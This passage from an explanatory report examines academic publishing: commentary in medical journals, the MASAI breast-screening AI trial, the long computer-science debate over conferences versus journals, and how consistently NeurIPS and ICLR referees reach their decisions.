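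| ChatGPT to March 2023 (Gödde and colleagues) | 160 | 13% | 4% | 75% | not listed |
| ChatGPT, first half of 2023 (Barrington and colleagues) | 267 | 30% | not listed | 66% | not listed |

The first two rows use the databases' labels, which can count a paper as an "article" even if it contains no new data. For the other rows, the researchers sorted the papers themselves or adapted a database's categories.

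### Why journals publish so much comment

Some of it comes from how medical journals work. When a leading journal publishes a trial, its editors often invite an outside expert to write an editorial for the same issue about how far doctors should act on the result. Readers who see a flaw send letters, and the investigators reply in print. One trial can lead to four or five items that a database indexes separately. Some publishers also issue referees' reports as separate items, and the figure of 23,306 papers for 2023 comes from one such report.

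Commentary is also quick to publish. *The scholarly footprint of ChatGPT* describes letters, notes and editorials as a fast route to recognition and possibly to a surge of citations. Journals can benefit too, because the impact factor, the usual measure of a journal's standing, counts citations to everything in the journal but divides them by the number of articles and surveys only. A much-cited editorial therefore raises the score without adding to the denominator. Editorials and letters were the most common type among the 20 most-cited papers in Barrington and colleagues' set.

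Barrington and colleagues write that promotion and funding in academic medicine often depend directly on how much a person has published. American medical students also compete on publications, and those who won training places in plastic surgery and neurosurgery had the most. If a committee counts indexed items, a one-page letter counts as much as a five-year trial.

Chatbots have made letters to journals easier to exploit, because letters don't normally go to referees. *Pandora's Box* recounts how Carlos Chaccour and Matthew Rudd received a letter criticizing their malaria paper that cited their own earlier work for claims it didn't support. They suspected that a machine had written it, and went through more than 730,000 letters from 20 years. Between 2023 and 2025, a small group of newcomers entered the top 5% of letter writers. Their letters appeared in 1,930 journals, including 175 letters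 in the *Lancet*. *The crisis of manufactured scholarship* reports a 376% rise in the number of authors who published ten or more letters in their first year of writing them. This rise came just after generative AI tools became widely available, which fits Chaccour and Rudd's suspicion but doesn't show who used a chatbot.

### Registration and checklists

Medical journals have much stricter rules for research that tests a treatment or device on patients. Since 2005 the leading ones have refused to publish a clinical trial unless the investigators registered it publicly before enrolling the first patient. The registration names the main outcome, so anyone can compare it with the paper and notice if the investigators emphasised a different measure because it came out better.

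Journals also ask for checklists. The best known are SPIRIT, for a trial's protocol, and CONSORT, for its results. Both have had AI versions since 2020, which require authors to state details such as the algorithm's version and how staff used its output. For example, the protocol for Capio St Göran Hospital's *Image analysis with artificial intelligence to increase precision in breast cancer screening* (2021) includes a section on the SPIRIT-AI guidelines and a commitment to register the trial before the first participant joins. There are also checklists for work without patients, such as the one Itani and colleagues followed for scoping reviews and the one Liu and Huang followed for bibliometric studies.

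Most reporting standards for medical AI come from medicine. *AI Model Reporting Standards in Health Care* compares 25 papers that propose or discuss such standards, 22 from clinical databases and three from technical ones. NeurIPS also has a checklist for authors, but a machine learning group doesn't have to register an experiment in advance. It can try twenty versions of a method and report only the best, and a referee may be unable to tell.

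Trials make up only a small part of the medical AI literature. Stanford HAI cites a review of more than 500 clinical AI studies, which found that nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real clinical data. In 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised 258 AI medical devices, most by routes that don't require a new trial. Of the devices with clinical studies, 2.4% had data from randomised trials.

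### One trial from registration to publication

MASAI is a Swedish trial of AI in breast cancer screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Sweden. In the AI group, a program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

The US trials registry posted *Mammography Screening With Artificial Intelligence (MASAI)* (2021) on 9 April 2021, and the first women joined three days later. Recruitment ended on 7 December 2022 with about 106,000 women. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. Measuring it took two years of follow-up, so the data weren't complete until December 2024.

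The investigators published parts of the result earlier. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and Larsson, August 2023) reported a safety check on the first 80,033 women. Screening with AI found enough cancers for the trial to be safe, and radiologists had 44% less reading to do. A second paper, in early 2025, covered all the women and reported that screening with AI found 29% more cancers.

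The main result came out at the end of January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The 12% difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial only set out to show that AI-supported reading was no worse. Screening caught 81% of the cancers in the AI group and 74% in the group without AI, with almost the same rate of false alarms.

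MASAI's main paper appeared 1,757 days after the trial was registered, about twelve times the 141 days from deadline to decision at NeurIPS in 2026. NeurIPS met five times in between. But the 141 days start only when the research is finished, or at least written up. In MASAI, recruitment took 604 days and follow-up 731, which leaves 419 days for collecting the last records, analysing them, writing the paper and getting it through the *Lancet*. That is about three times the NeurIPS wait. The other three-quarters of the time went on recruiting women and waiting to see which of them developed cancer, and a faster journal couldn't have shortened that.

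### Reliable, or out of date

The case for waiting is that the early papers couldn't answer the main question. A program that finds more cancers may be finding slow-growing ones that would never have harmed anyone. Interval cancer rates that hold steady or fall are better evidence that radiologists can safely do less reading. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, counted the trial's size, randomisation and real-world setting among its strengths.

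MASAI tested Transpara version 1.7.0, and a hospital buying the program in 2026 will probably get a newer version, to which the trial's results may not apply. This problem seems manageable for mammography, because the task hasn't changed and researchers can run both versions on the same stored images to check that the new one is no worse. The FDA already works on a similar principle, since most AI devices reach the American market as modifications of existing ones and rely on the earlier evidence.

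The objection is much stronger for chatbots. Barrington and colleagues noted in 2023 that GPT-4 scored higher on standardised exams than the model before it and made up less information. Even a careful study of the older model was therefore out of date as a guide to what chatbots could do. Surveys have the same problem. Itani and colleagues stopped searching in October 2023, but their paper appeared in November 2025. By then, the ten papers it covered on ChatGPT in healthcare education were all at least two years old.

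MASAI's investigators dealt with part of the problem by publishing in stages. This gave hospitals short of radiologists the result on reading time two and a half years before the main result. The investigators stated in the earlier paper that follow-up was still under way.

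## Computer science: do conference papers count as much as journal articles?

Medical schools promote people largely on their journal articles, and in the 1990s many universities judged computer scientists the same way. A candidate for tenure, a permanent post at an American university, could have an excellent conference record and still seem to have published very little. The long dispute about conference papers grew out of that problem.

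### The 1999 memo

In August 1999 the board of the Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, approved the memo *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure* (Patterson, Snyder and Ullman, 1999). The memo starts from a remark by the computer scientist Fred Brooks that a new fact about nature is a contribution however small it is, but anyone can make a new program or chip, so a researcher has to show that the new one is better. Experimental computer scientists do that by building the system, measuring it and letting colleagues use it.

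The three argued that conferences were the better outlet for these researchers. A conference paper was published in seven months, while a journal article took one to two years. The conference paper also had more referees, four or five compared with two or three, and its authors could present it to their peers. Journals were better only in allowing more pages and more time to polish.

The memo's preference for conferences was narrower than its later reputation suggests. It applied to experimentalists, since theorists had a long tradition of extending their conference papers for journals. The figures came from a 1994 report and were already five years old, and the number of referees doesn't measure how carefully each one reads. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman also treated any venue, conference or journal, as indirect evidence, and wanted committees to rely on letters from experts who knew the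 work.

### The essays of 2009

Ten years later Vardi (2009), in *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research*, credited the memo with making conference publication legitimate, but asked whether the field was wrong to rely on it. Moshe Vardi edited *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of a large professional society, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), so the question reached a wide audience. His main worry was that conference committees work under too much time pressure to referee papers carefully. People expected journals to do that afterwards, but only a small fraction of conference papers ever reached one. He also rejected the argument that computing needed conferences for speed, because physicists already had arXiv and the journal *Science* typically reached a decision in two months.

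Dan Reed, the CRA's chair, had taken a similar position earlier that year in *Publishing Quarks* (2009). He wanted conference papers to announce work that authors would then publish at length in journals, and he asked journal referees to review faster.

In *Time for Computer Science to Grow Up* (2009), the theorist Lance Fortnow argued that conferences had taken on the job of rating papers and people, which made them worse at bringing the field together. The big conferences turned away good papers to stay selective, and new conferences sprang up to take them. Theoretical computer science alone had about a dozen conferences in the United States, and few drew many people without an accepted paper. Fortnow proposed that researchers use online archives for speed and journals for reputation. Conferences would meet less often, accept every reasonable paper and stop publishing proceedings. He also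 asked the Computing Research Association (CRA) to issue a new statement, arguing that two or three careful journal reports were worth more than four or five rushed ones.

Fortnow's most striking evidence was about the Gödel Prize, which goes to outstanding papers in theoretical computer science after they have appeared in a journal. The top theory conferences had initially rejected, or never published, nearly half of the winners. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes papers that may never have been submitted to those conferences, and he gives no matching figure for journal rejections of the winners. It does suggest that a paper's absence from the top conferences was weak evidence against its quality.

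### The replies

Vardi (2010) reported in *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research* that most of the reaction was sympathetic. Filippo Menczer, for example, proposed abolishing conference proceedings. The best objection came from Jano van Hemert, who pointed out that most computing journals took at least a year to decide on a paper, while editors in other fields took weeks or even days. Vardi had no systematic data, but he accepted that the journals were slow and blamed researchers, who meet conference deadlines but let journal papers sit because they take journals less seriously. The delays, in turn, give researchers another reason not to take journals seriously.

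In *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination* (2011), Joseph Halpern and David Parkes suggested that authors post papers online and journals certify them, with no deadlines and few page limits. They were especially concerned about people who work across fields. Some leading biology journals refused work that had already appeared at a computational biology conference, so a researcher who published at a conference respected by computer scientists could lose the chance to publish the work in a journal respected by biologists.

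Grudin (2011), in *Technology, Conferences, and Community*, doubted that the field could go back to relying on journals. In his account, word processing let American organisers produce decent proceedings before the meeting in the early 1980s, and the ACM printed extra copies and sold them cheaply by post. Conference papers then reached libraries much as journals did. European and Asian proceedings rarely circulated after the meeting, so researchers there still needed journals. This explains why physics and neuroscience kept their journals, which the need for speed can't explain because those fields are also fast and competitive. The ACM and its counterpart for engineers, the IEEE, had also let authors republish conference papers in journals almost unchanged. They ended that in the early 1990s, which made it harder to turn a conference paper into a journal article.

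*Computer Science Should Stay Young* (Barak, 2016) later gave the fullest defence of conferences. It argued that the time available for refereeing is the same whether a field uses journals or conferences. If researchers write 1,000 papers a year and spend 6,000 hours refereeing them, each paper gets an average of six hours under either system. Deadlines save effort too. As chair of a theory conference, Barak handled more papers in six months than he could have in decades as a journal editor, because the referees had signed up in advance. Conference committees also change every year and include younger people, so no fixed group of editors decides what the field reads.

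The arithmetic is right about the total reviewing hours but leaves out how they are spent. A paper that three conferences reject in turn may get its six hours as three short readings by reviewers who haven't seen it before, while a journal's referees can spend the second and third readings checking what the authors changed. Barak himself thought journals were better at verifying and polishing papers, and conferences at picking out work of broad interest. He favoured schemes in which a journal takes papers a conference has already chosen and goes straight to revision.

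### Three answers in one year

Several researchers tried to settle the matter by counting citations. In 2010 *Communications* published three such studies, and their conclusions differed.

In *Conference Paper Selectivity and Impact*, Chen and Konstan (2010) compared 14,017 full conference papers with 10,277 journal articles that the ACM published between 1970 and 2005. Conference papers averaged 2.15 citations in their first two years, excluding self-citations, and journal articles averaged 1.53. Conferences that accepted fewer than 20% of submissions averaged as many as 3.5 citations per paper, while those that accepted more than 55% averaged under 0.5. Journal articles were cited about as often as papers from conferences with a 30% acceptance rate.

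Freyne and colleagues looked up 8,764 AI and machine learning papers, most from 2000 to 2003, in Google Scholar. The papers came from 15 conferences and 15 journals, which they compared by median citations. AAAI had a median of 20 and IJCAI 17. Mid-ranking journals had medians between 8 and 19, and leading journals, such as *Machine Learning*, 30 or more. The leading conferences therefore matched the mid-ranking journals, but even those journals were in the top half of computing journals by impact factor.

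Franceschet found that journal articles were cited far more often, on average, than conference papers. He searched Web of Science, including its new index of conference proceedings, for papers on ten popular computing topics. Conference papers made up 78% of the results but received only 33% of the citations, an average of 0.71 each against 5.41 for journal articles. In a second count, covering the ten countries with the most scientific impact, the averages were 1.77 and 7.73. He concluded that authors would gain more from a few polished journal articles than from many hurried conference papers. That doesn't follow from the averages, because they don't show how many citations the same paper would have received in the other kind of venue.

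### Why the answers differ

Much of the disagreement comes from which venues a study includes. *Comparing the scientific impact of conference and journal publications in computer science* (Rahm, 2008) used a Microsoft database of some 900,000 computing papers. The 100 most-cited journals averaged 7.5 citations per paper, and the 100 most-cited conference series averaged 7.3. Across all venues, Rahm's totals work out at 5.2 for journals and 3.0 for conferences. The gap is wider across all venues because 71% of the conference papers appeared outside the top 100 series, where papers averaged 1.3 citations, while 41% of the journal articles appeared outside the top 100 journals.

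Conference papers can even be cited more than journal articles when only a subfield's best venues are compared. Rahm also examined ten years of database research in Google Scholar and found that papers at the field's two top conferences received many more citations on average than articles in its two top journals.

Vrettas and Sanderson (2015), in *Conferences vs. journals in computer science*, dealt with the problem by sorting venues into four quality grades assigned by Australian academics. They used 195,513 conference papers and 108,600 journal articles from 2007 to 2011, and took citation counts from Microsoft Academic Search, a later version of the database Rahm had used. Among papers of five pages or more, those at the top conferences (graded A*) averaged 9.5 citations and those in A* journals 7.0. Conferences and journals tied at 4.8 in grade A, and journals led by 3.5 to 2.7 in grade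 B and by 2.6 to 1.8 in grade C.

They also give overall averages of 4.7 for conferences and 4.5 for journals, but these are unweighted means of the four grades' averages, so the small A* group counts as much as the large C group. Weighting each grade by its number of papers gives about 3.6 for conferences and 4.3 for journals. The A* comparison may also mislead, because that grade covers 11% of the conference papers but 19% of the journal articles, and a more selective top grade tends to have a higher average even if the two literatures are equally good.

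| Study and venues | Citations from | Measure | Conference papers | Journal articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahm, top 100 of each type | Microsoft Libra | mean | 7.3 | 7.5 |
| Rahm, all venues (calculated) | Microsoft Libra | mean | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| Chen and Konstan, ACM | ACM | mean after two years | 2.15 | 1.53 |
| Chen and Konstan, ACM before 2003 | ACM | mean after four years | 3.16 | 4.03 |
| Freyne and colleagues, AAAI and the leading AI journals | Google Scholar | median | 20 | 30 or more |
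| Franceschet, ten topics | Web of Science | mean | 0.71 | 5.41 |
| Vrettas and Sanderson, grade A* | Microsoft Academic Search | mean | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| Vrettas and Sanderson, all grades (calculated) | Microsoft Academic Search | mean | 3.6 | 4.3 |

The choice between mean and median matters because a few papers collect most of the citations. Suppose a conference publishes ten papers, which receive 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 citations. The mean is 3 and so is the median, the midpoint between the fifth and sixth values. If the last two papers instead introduced a method that the whole field adopted, and received 81 and 100 citations, the mean would rise to 20 but the median would still be 3. An author with an ordinary paper at that conference should still expect about three citations.

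Real citation counts are about as lopsided. In Chen and Konstan's data, more than 70% of papers had at most two citations. Vrettas and Sanderson found that average citation rates varied about twice as much among A* conferences as among A* journals, with a few conferences far above the rest. Those outliers raise the mean for conferences but have little effect on the median, which Freyne and colleagues used.

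The choice of citation database also affects the comparison. Rahm calculated impact factors for the same two journals in the database field from Google Scholar and from Web of Science, and the Google Scholar figures were much higher because Web of Science missed many citations from conference papers. Missing these citations lowers the counts for conference papers more than those for journal articles. In Franceschet's data, conference papers supplied 67% of the citations to other conference papers but only 44% of the citations to journal articles, so a database that ignored citations from conference papers would make the gap about 1.7 times as wide. Franceschet's gap on the ten topics is nearly eightfold, and his database did index some conferences, so most of the gap must have another cause. The main one is probably that his conference papers came from every kind of meeting, including many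 whose papers hardly anyone reads.

When Chen and Konstan counted citations over four years instead of two, journal articles overtook conference papers, averaging 4.03 citations to 3.16, though papers from conferences that accepted under 25% of submissions still did better than journal articles. Some of the journal articles were longer versions of conference papers, and nobody traced which version later authors cited. Citations to one version don't count toward the other, so the averages could understate either journals or conferences.

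In *Author-Based Analysis of Conference versus Journal Publication in Computer Science*, Jinseok Kim (2018) used the DBLP bibliography to compare the conference papers and journal articles of 517,763 authors who had published both between 1959 and 2016. On average, 29% of an author's coauthors and 17% of the words in their titles appeared in both kinds of paper. Kim concluded that conferences and journals are separate channels, and that most conference papers aren't drafts of journal articles. Earlier studies he cites support this, with estimates that 25% to 33% of conference papers lead to a journal article. Grudin put the figure at no more than 15% for selective conferences on human-computer interaction.

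Kim's overlap figures are weaker evidence than those estimates. Two conference papers by the same person may not share many title words either, and about one in six of the authors he studied had only one conference paper and one journal article. Comparing random halves of each author's conference papers would show how much overlap to expect among conference papers alone.

These studies are all dated. The newest papers in their citation counts are from 2011, before the machine learning conferences grew so much. Only Freyne and colleagues looked at AI on its own. Chen and Konstan point out that ACM data also undercount AI, because other publishers put out much of the research.

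### What citations can't show

Citations partly measure how many people notice a paper. Freyne and colleagues compared AAAI with its European counterpart, ECAI, which covered the same subject and was equally selective. The median was 20 citations for AAAI and 7 for ECAI. They suggested that researchers outside Europe miss European papers, and that authors save their best work for the bigger meeting. If the first explanation is right, equally good papers get different counts, but citations alone can't separate the two explanations.

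Chen and Konstan tested whether papers at selective conferences get more citations only because those conferences reject more weak papers. For a conference that had accepted 90 of 300 submissions, they took the 30 most-cited papers as the best 10% of the pool, and they did the same for the others. The best papers from selective conferences were generally still cited more. Picking the best papers with hindsight favours lenient conferences, which have more accepted papers to pick from, so this is fairly good evidence that reputation matters as well as filtering. But the best papers from conferences that accepted 10–15% received fewer citations than those from conferences that accepted 15–20%, perhaps because very strict committees reject unusual work.

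Fortnow replied on his blog, in *Conference Acceptance Rates* (2010), that the correlation is unsurprising because authors accept worse odds at a more prestigious conference. Low acceptance rates would then result from prestige, and an organiser who just rejected more papers might gain nothing.

Citations also don't measure whether a paper is correct. Halpern and Parkes note that conference referees rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal referees do, and a paper with a faulty proof can collect citations for years before anyone finds the error. None of the citation studies measured errors, although Vardi thought careful refereeing was the main thing conferences lacked.

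### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The CRA never made the reversal Fortnow asked for. *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, July 2025) advises university leaders that competitive conferences are the primary outlet for computing research and "on par with or preferred to journals". The same group's longer *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (September 2025) tells committees that a venue's quality is a useful guide to a paper's impact but "not definitive", the same words the CRA used in 1999.

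The CRA's concern has moved from the type of paper to the number of papers. In a memo for the CRA, announced in Wright's *Best Practices in Evaluating Scholarship in Hiring, Tenure, and Promotion* (2015), Batya Friedman and Fred Schneider asked universities to put quality before quantity. By 2025 Amato and colleagues were linking the habit of counting papers to predatory journals, colluding referees, and submissions largely written by AI. They also note that some subfields now send papers through journal review before the conference, which gives researchers a journal article for employers who insist on one but sometimes means a longer wait.

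American departments have included conferences in their rules. Swarthmore College's *CS Department Tenure Guidelines* call conferences the typical premier venue, and the department gives the college's tenure committee the 1999 memo with each candidate's file. The University of Alaska Fairbanks used the memo to justify separate promotion criteria for computer scientists. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues* lists both journals and conferences as acceptable outlets.

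Conference papers are also eligible in Britain's Research Excellence Framework (REF), which grades university research. The proposed open-access rules for 2029 cover both conference papers and journal articles, according to the University of Warwick's comparison of the REF 2021 and REF 2029 policies. Of the 185,594 items universities submitted in 2021, 82% were journal articles, up from 62% in the 1996 exercise, according to McKenna (2026), in *ARMA REF Forum Keynote Presentation Slides*. Those figures cover every subject, so they don't show how the computing panel treats a NeurIPS paper.

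Hungary is changing how it counts conference papers. In *Beyond Journals*, Tapolcai, Jelasity and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which young researchers had to choose between journal articles, which help them get doctorates and grants in Hungary, and conference papers, which help them get jobs abroad. They knew of only three doctoral schools whose regulations explicitly recognised good conference papers. In 2026 the funding contract of HUN-REN, the national research network, began to include papers from conferences graded A* or A. Tapolcai and colleagues want evaluators to treat a paper from an A* conference as equal to an article in the top 10% of journals, and a paper from an A conference as equal to one in the top quarter.

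Their evidence is that the strongest conference authors leave. Of 56 researchers with Hungarian ties and at least 12 A* papers, or the equivalent in lower grades, 43 now work abroad and 12 are active in Hungary. The journal rules may have pushed some of them out. But better-paid posts and larger groups abroad would attract the same people, and working somewhere that values conferences would itself lead them to publish more conference papers.

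Elsewhere, conferences already count for more than journals for some purposes. Tapolcai and colleagues report that the Technion in Israel requires a first-author A* paper before a doctoral defence, and that the formal membership criteria of ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, include top conferences but not journals. Chinese departments often use the China Computer Federation's ranking. The computing school at the China University of Petroleum (2025), for instance, posts a list of upcoming deadlines sorted by the federation's classes.

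The grades A* and A come from a ranking that the Computing Research and Education Association of Australasia (CORE) started and now runs as ICORE with Italian and Spanish computing societies. Its committees consider citation and acceptance rates and the organisers' records. In ICORE's *2026 rankings updates*, the coordinator warns that an A* conference isn't necessarily cited more than an A one, and that the star marks a flagship. Tapolcai and colleagues nevertheless count one A* paper as three A papers, reasoning that A* papers are about a third as common as papers graded A or better.

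The 2026 round also changed how some already published papers count. Six of the 34 conferences that ICORE had called in for review sent no submission, and it moved four of those from A to B on limited data. In the same round it lowered ITP, a conference on computer-checked proofs, from A to B. In *Core Rankings 2026*, Srinivas (2026) told colleagues in that field that the grades affect young researchers' careers, travel money and grant applications. A committee that uses the current grade instead of the one from the year of publication will now mark down papers that ITP accepted when it was an A conference.

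## NeurIPS and ICLR: how a conference chooses papers, and how consistently

Evaluators who count A* papers rely on referees at a few very large conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS has twice had two separate committees judge the same papers, which gives unusually direct evidence of how much a decision depends on which referees review the paper.

### How many papers the conferences handle

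The main track of NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. In 2020 it received 9,467.

ICLR received 19,525 correctly formatted submissions for 2026. The organisers desk-rejected 779, authors withdrew 5,042, and the conference accepted 5,355 and rejected 8,408. These figures add up to 59 more than the total, so a few papers may be counted twice. The acceptance rate was 27.4% of submissions, or 39% of the papers that reached a decision. Many authors presumably withdrew after reading discouraging reviews, so 27.4% is closer to the odds a typical author faced at the deadline. Paper Copilot also counts withdrawn papers in its totals, unless the authors withdrew after the decision.

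ICML 2026 received 24,661 main-track submissions, twice as many as the year before, and accepted 6,552 (ICML, 2026). Sokolov and Kogan (2026) report in *NeurIPS 2026* that NeurIPS accepted 7,896 main-track papers that year, about 50% more than in 2025. At the 2025 acceptance rate, that would mean about 32,000 submissions. Their figure for ICML is exactly 200 lower than the conference's own, so one of the two may be a typo.

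Figures for older years come mostly from secondary sources. In the table below, the 2015 numbers come from Wikipedia's article *International Conference on Machine Learning*, and the 2025 numbers come from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*. For 2024, the table uses 2,610 accepted papers, the number for which Paper Copilot's *ICML 2024 Venue Overview* has author data. The site lists a total of 2,944, the sum of its posters, spotlights and orals, but it seems to have counted spotlights and orals (papers the organisers single out for attention) twice.

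| Conference | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2014 | 1,678 | 414 | 24.7% |
| ICML 2015 | 1,037 | 270 | 26.0% |
| ICML 2024 | 9,653 | 2,610 | 27.0% |
| ICML 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| ICLR 2026 | 19,525 | 5,355 | 27.4% |
| ICML 2026 | 24,661 | 6,552 | 26.6% |

Submissions to ICML grew 24-fold in eleven years, but the acceptance rate hardly changed. The NeurIPS chairs say that lack of space played a negligible role in their 2025 decisions and that they accepted fewer papers than the venue could hold. If referees applied a fixed standard, it would be odd for about a quarter of papers to meet it every year while the authors changed so much. More likely, referees and chairs have a rough idea of the right proportion to accept and adjust the standard to fit.

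Refereeing on this scale takes thousands of volunteers. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 referees wrote 76,139 reports, about four each and about four per submission. NeurIPS 2025 had 20,518 referees, 1,663 area chairs (one for every 13 papers) and 199 senior area chairs, who supervise the area chairs. To fill these posts the organisers had to accept more self-nominated people, so more of the area chairs were new to the job. The subject also changes quickly, which makes it hard even for specialists to keep up. Kim, Lee and Lee (2025), in *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*, found that on average 17% of the top 20 keywords at a major AI conference change each year.

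Decisions mostly follow the referees' scores. The chairs look more closely at papers whose scores and recommendation don't match, and they usually go with what the area chair and senior area chair agree on. In 2025 some area chairs argued successfully for papers that referees disliked. Others found serious flaws that the referees had missed, and NeurIPS rejected those papers despite their high scores. The authors had no chance to answer the new objections, because doing that fairly for everyone would have added weeks to the schedule.

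### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, divided the referees into two committees and sent about a tenth of the submissions to both. Of the 166 papers that received two independent decisions, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 26%.

The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* and concluded that about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference repeated its reviews.

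The two numbers describe the same result. Agreement looks high because most submissions are papers that both committees reject. If each committee accepts 23 of 100 papers and they disagree on 23, then each accepts 11 or 12 papers that the other rejects, which is about half of its list. In general, if each committee accepts a share *a* of the papers and they disagree on a share *d*, the fraction of the accepted list that changes is *d*/(2*a*). This is half when the committees disagree on as many papers as each one accepts, which was nearly the case both times.

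Two committees that each accepted 23% of papers at random would still agree on most of them, disagreeing on 2 × 0.23 × 0.77, or about 35%. The real committees disagreed on 23%, about a third less than chance would produce. The same calculation for 2014 also gives a reduction of about a third. Referees clearly know something about which papers are better, but two committees agree much less than most readers of a list of accepted papers probably imagine.

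NeurIPS received more than five times as many submissions in 2021 as in 2014, and its decisions were no less consistent, so growth alone had not made refereeing more arbitrary by then. It is less clear whether that still holds. The 2025 chairs believe that scale makes decisions noisier, and since 2021 submissions have more than doubled again and referees have been able to use chatbots to write their reports.

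Beygelzimer and colleagues also found that accepting fewer papers would probably make the process more arbitrary. Committees are better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones, and a stricter conference would depend more on the ranking, which they do badly. One committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other picked as spotlights.

Some of the disagreement may be reasonable. ICLR tells authors that referees judge whether a paper's claims are correct, which is mostly objective, and whether they are significant, which is "entirely subjective". Two careful committees could agree that a proof is correct and still disagree about whether it is significant. The experiments recorded only the decisions, so they can't show how many of the disputed papers had an error that one committee missed.

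### Scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence revisited the 2014 data in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). They estimated that half of the variation in referees' scores was subjective, meaning that it came from the individual referee rather than from qualities other referees would also see. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between a paper's score and its later citation count.

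They also searched for the rejected papers and found a little over half of them, on arXiv or at other venues. Among these, papers with higher scores did tend to have more citations. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the 2014 process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones, which fits the later finding about selectivity.

Three problems weaken the comparison between accepted and rejected papers, though none of them is evidence that a high score at acceptance predicts influence. Accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a correlation is harder to detect in a narrow range. Publication at NeurIPS also brings readers to every accepted paper, which may even out differences that would otherwise show. The rejected papers in the comparison are probably the better ones, since authors tend to abandon the worst.

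### What happens when authors try again

Suppose every paper has a 25% chance of acceptance each time its authors submit it, regardless of earlier rejections. The chance of three rejections in a row is 0.75³, or 42%, so a paper has a 58% chance of getting in within three rounds. A fourth round raises this to 68%. Authors can get through three rounds in about a year. For instance, ICML announced its 2026 decisions on 30 April, and the NeurIPS deadline was six days later.

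Resubmission adds to referees' work. If each committee accepts 25% of papers, and authors stop after an acceptance or four tries, 75% of papers are submitted a second time, 56% a third time and 42% a fourth. The average is 2.7 submissions per paper, and 63% of all submissions are papers that another committee has already rejected. At ICLR's rate of about four reports per submission, referees write nearly eleven reports for each paper.

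Real papers depart from this model because a rejection is evidence that a paper is weaker than average, so its chances are lower the next time. The NeurIPS experiments help estimate how much lower. If two committees each accept 25% of papers and agree on half of those, then both accept 12.5%, and the second committee alone accepts another 12.5%. That second group comes from the 75% that the first committee rejected, so an unchanged paper rejected by one committee has about a one in six chance with the next, instead of one in four.

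Beyond the second round, the chance of acceptance depends on how the chances vary between papers. One simple assumption is that they follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. The beta distribution that fits both facts (an average of 25%, and even odds for a paper that another committee has accepted) gives a chance of one in eight in the third round and one in ten in the fourth.

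| Round | Accepted by this round, if every paper has a 25% chance | Chance in this round, if papers differ | Accepted by this round, if papers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 44% | 17% | 38% |
| 3 | 58% | 12.5% | 45% |
| 4 | 68% | 10% | 51% |

On these assumptions, a paper has a 45% chance of acceptance within three rounds, rather than 58%, and the number of submissions per paper rises to 2.9 because authors keep resubmitting weak papers. Neither version accounts for authors often improving a paper between rounds, which raises its chances, or for many giving up early or moving to a less selective conference, which reduces the number of submissions. A conference's published acceptance rate also averages over new and resubmitted papers, so a paper submitted for the first time should have a somewhat better chance than that rate.

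Resubmitting a paper that is already written is worthwhile even with a one-in-six chance of acceptance. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*, by Su and Su, describes a cycle in which noisy scores encourage authors to submit more borderline papers, hoping to get lucky. The extra papers leave referees with less time for each one, which presumably makes the scores even noisier.

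### Making authors referee, and limiting what they submit

Authors' submissions create the reviewing work, so organisers have started to make authors do more of it. In 2025 NeurIPS withheld the reports on a referee's own papers until they had turned in the reports they owed. It could also reject the papers of "grossly negligent" referees, and did so in 11 cases. The computer vision conference CVPR had rejected 19 papers under a similar rule the same year, according to Kim and colleagues.

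ICML went further in 2026. Submitters had to name an author of each paper who was qualified to referee, and anyone submitting four or more papers had to serve in some role. ICML could desk-reject every paper by an author who failed in these duties. If one paper involved abuse of the system, such as collusion or low-quality machine-written text, ICML could also reject all other submissions by any of its authors, including those of a group leader who knew nothing about the abuse. The best quarter of referees got free registration.

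ICLR has chosen to limit submissions instead. For its 2027 conference, nobody may appear on more than 20 papers, and authors may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to referee. The organisers published the numbers behind the second rule. About 20% of the submissions for 2026 had no such author, the conference desk-rejected a quarter of these, and it accepted the remainder at about half the usual rate. (These figures don't fit the others ICLR has published, since a quarter of 20% of 19,525 is about 980 papers and the retrospective counts 779 desk rejections in all. The 20% may include papers that failed the format check.)

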